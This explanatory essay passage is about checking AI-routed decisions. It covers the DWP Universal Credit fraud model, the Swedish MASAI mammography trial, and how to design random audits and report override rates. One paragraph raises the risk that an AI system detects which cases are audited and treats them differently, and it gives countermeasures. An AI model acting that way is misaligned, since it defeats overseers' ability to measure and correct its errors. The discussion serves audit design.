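In August 2026, the IMA, a regulator that protects EU citizens' rights in the UK, closed its own inquiry. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says the department showed the regulator that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. The regulator couldn't publish the evidence because it was classified. Even if the model doesn't use nationality, other inputs that vary with nationality could produce the difference in referrals.

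A further assessment followed in 2026. Trendall had reported in April that the assessment would cover the retraining. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, is about the model's effectiveness. The Public Accounts Committee published it on 3 September.

The next month an MP, Ben Spencer, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister gave no referral figures, but replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That wording may not cover an employee's check of an advance request, so the answer doesn't conflict with the model's existence.

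DWP is also testing a model that would select existing Universal Credit claims for review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab say that only 21% of these reviews now find a payment error. If the model raises that share, DWP will still need to review a random sample of the claims the model doesn't select to know whether DWP is finding more errors overall or just reviewing fewer people.

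### Breast screening checked against later cancers

Most wrong decisions go unnoticed unless someone audits them. Missed cancers often come to light without an audit, because many of the women develop symptoms and are diagnosed before their next screening. Doctors call cancers found this way interval cancers. A Swedish trial called MASAI used them to test AI routing without relying on the judgement of the people who read the images.

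The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard double reading. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, in the full trial, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, with 44.2% less reading work. But neither the number of cancers found nor the number of overrides includes cancers that everyone missed. The main test was therefore the number of interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues (2026) counted for up to two years after the last scheduled screening (*Interval cancer, sensitivity,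 and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This met the trial's standard for non-inferiority, meaning that the AI arrangement was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but that difference is based on only about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so headlines that AI "cuts" them overstate the result.

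Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* reports that specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity resembles a catch rate for the whole system. As a rough check using the trial's figures, dividing the 6.4 found by the total of 6.4 found and 1.55 missed gives 80.5%.

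Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared after the follow-up ended or never caused symptoms. If many were harmless, the higher sensitivity partly reflects unnecessary diagnoses. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a genuine benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

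The trial also can't isolate the effect of routing. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* points out that the software gave radiologists decision support as well as choosing how many of them read each mammogram. That help may have led them to find more cancers, despite fewer second readings. Every mammogram still had at least one human reader, so the trial didn't test what happens when no human reads one. MASAI is good evidence for moving a threshold between one radiologist and two, in one country with one program.

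### Objections to random audits

The most obvious drawback is that audits take reviewers' time. If auditing a case took as long as reviewing one, auditing two samples of 1,000 would take the time needed to review 2,000 band C cases, where reviewers would have corrected 128 errors. The audit would find about 44. Even if the organisation corrected all of those, each round would leave about 84 more people with wrong decisions. Careful audits take longer than ordinary reviews, so the actual number would be higher.

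The cost of an audit hardly grows with the number of decisions, because a random sample of 1,000 gives almost the same precision whether it comes from 85,000 decisions or 85 million. An audit is therefore more expensive for a small insurer, relative to its size, than for a large platform. The insurer might audit once a year or pool results over several months.

Some of the burden falls on the people whose cases are chosen. A control-group referral can delay payment to an honest claimant, and a random claim audit requires a doctor to find records. Auditing a decision after it takes effect avoids the delay but may come too late to undo a harmful mistake.

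Random samples also tend to miss rare, catastrophic errors. If two of the 85,000 unreviewed decisions were catastrophic, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 2% chance of including either. An organisation can sample high-stakes cases more heavily, investigate every complaint about them and use planted test cases like those in the coding-agent study. If a single error would be intolerable, having people review every case in that category makes more sense than relying on an audit.

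Auditors make mistakes too, and small ones matter when errors are rare. Suppose auditors notice 90% of real errors but wrongly fault 1% of correct decisions. In the unreviewed sample they would report an error rate of 1.84% instead of 0.94%, and more than half of their findings would be false. If $s$ is the share of real errors they notice and $f$ the share of correct decisions they fault, the organisation can correct the result:

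$$\text{true error rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{s - f}$$

It then has to know $s$ and $f$, for example by having a panel of specialists decide some of the audited cases again. Checking only the apparent errors would remove false findings but would not reveal missed errors. If the auditors had the same training as the reviewers, they might misunderstand a rule in the same way, and both samples would look reassuring.

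Some disagreements are about what counts as an error rather than the facts of a case. When claimants don't properly declare income from other benefits, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sometimes classes the overpayment as the claimant's error, even though its own records show the income. The National Audit Office classes these as the department's errors. DWP estimated that failing to take such income into account led to £62 million in overpayments in 2025–26. An organisation that can reclassify errors after an audit can improve its reported results without making better decisions, so it should set the definitions before the audit.

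An audit is also useless if the system can detect which cases it covers and handles them differently. It is safest to draw the sample after the AI has made its decision, using random numbers the system can't access and records it can't edit. For control-group referrals, the AI should also have fixed its score before the draw. Reviewers, too, will take more care with cases they recognise as audited. Withholding the source of a referral, as DWP does, helps only if the control cases aren't obviously harmless.

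### What to publish beside an override rate

An organisation that reports an override rate should say whether the rate is per reviewed case or per decision, and publish enough for readers to tell why it changed. An insurer in the position of the four-band example could publish the following figures from before and after a model update that inflated the model's scores. The mix of claim types is invented.

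| Figure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate per reviewed case | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| Override rate per decision | 1.84% | 0.92% |
| Threshold history | No change | Same threshold, new model version |
| Review share | 15% | 7.5% |
| Case mix (injury claims among reviewed cases) | 40% | 40% |
| Errors found in 1,000 unreviewed decisions | 9 (0.5–1.7%) | 21 (1.4–3.2%) |
| Errors found in 1,000 upheld decisions | 35 (2.5–4.8%) | 35 (2.5–4.8%) |

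The threshold history has to include model updates, and the audit results need their sample sizes and selection method.

Fraud teams have a legitimate reason not to publish exact thresholds. They can still publish the date and direction of each change and give the values only to a regulator, who should also be able to draw the audit samples. A fraudster would learn very little about avoiding detection from the review share and the two error rates.
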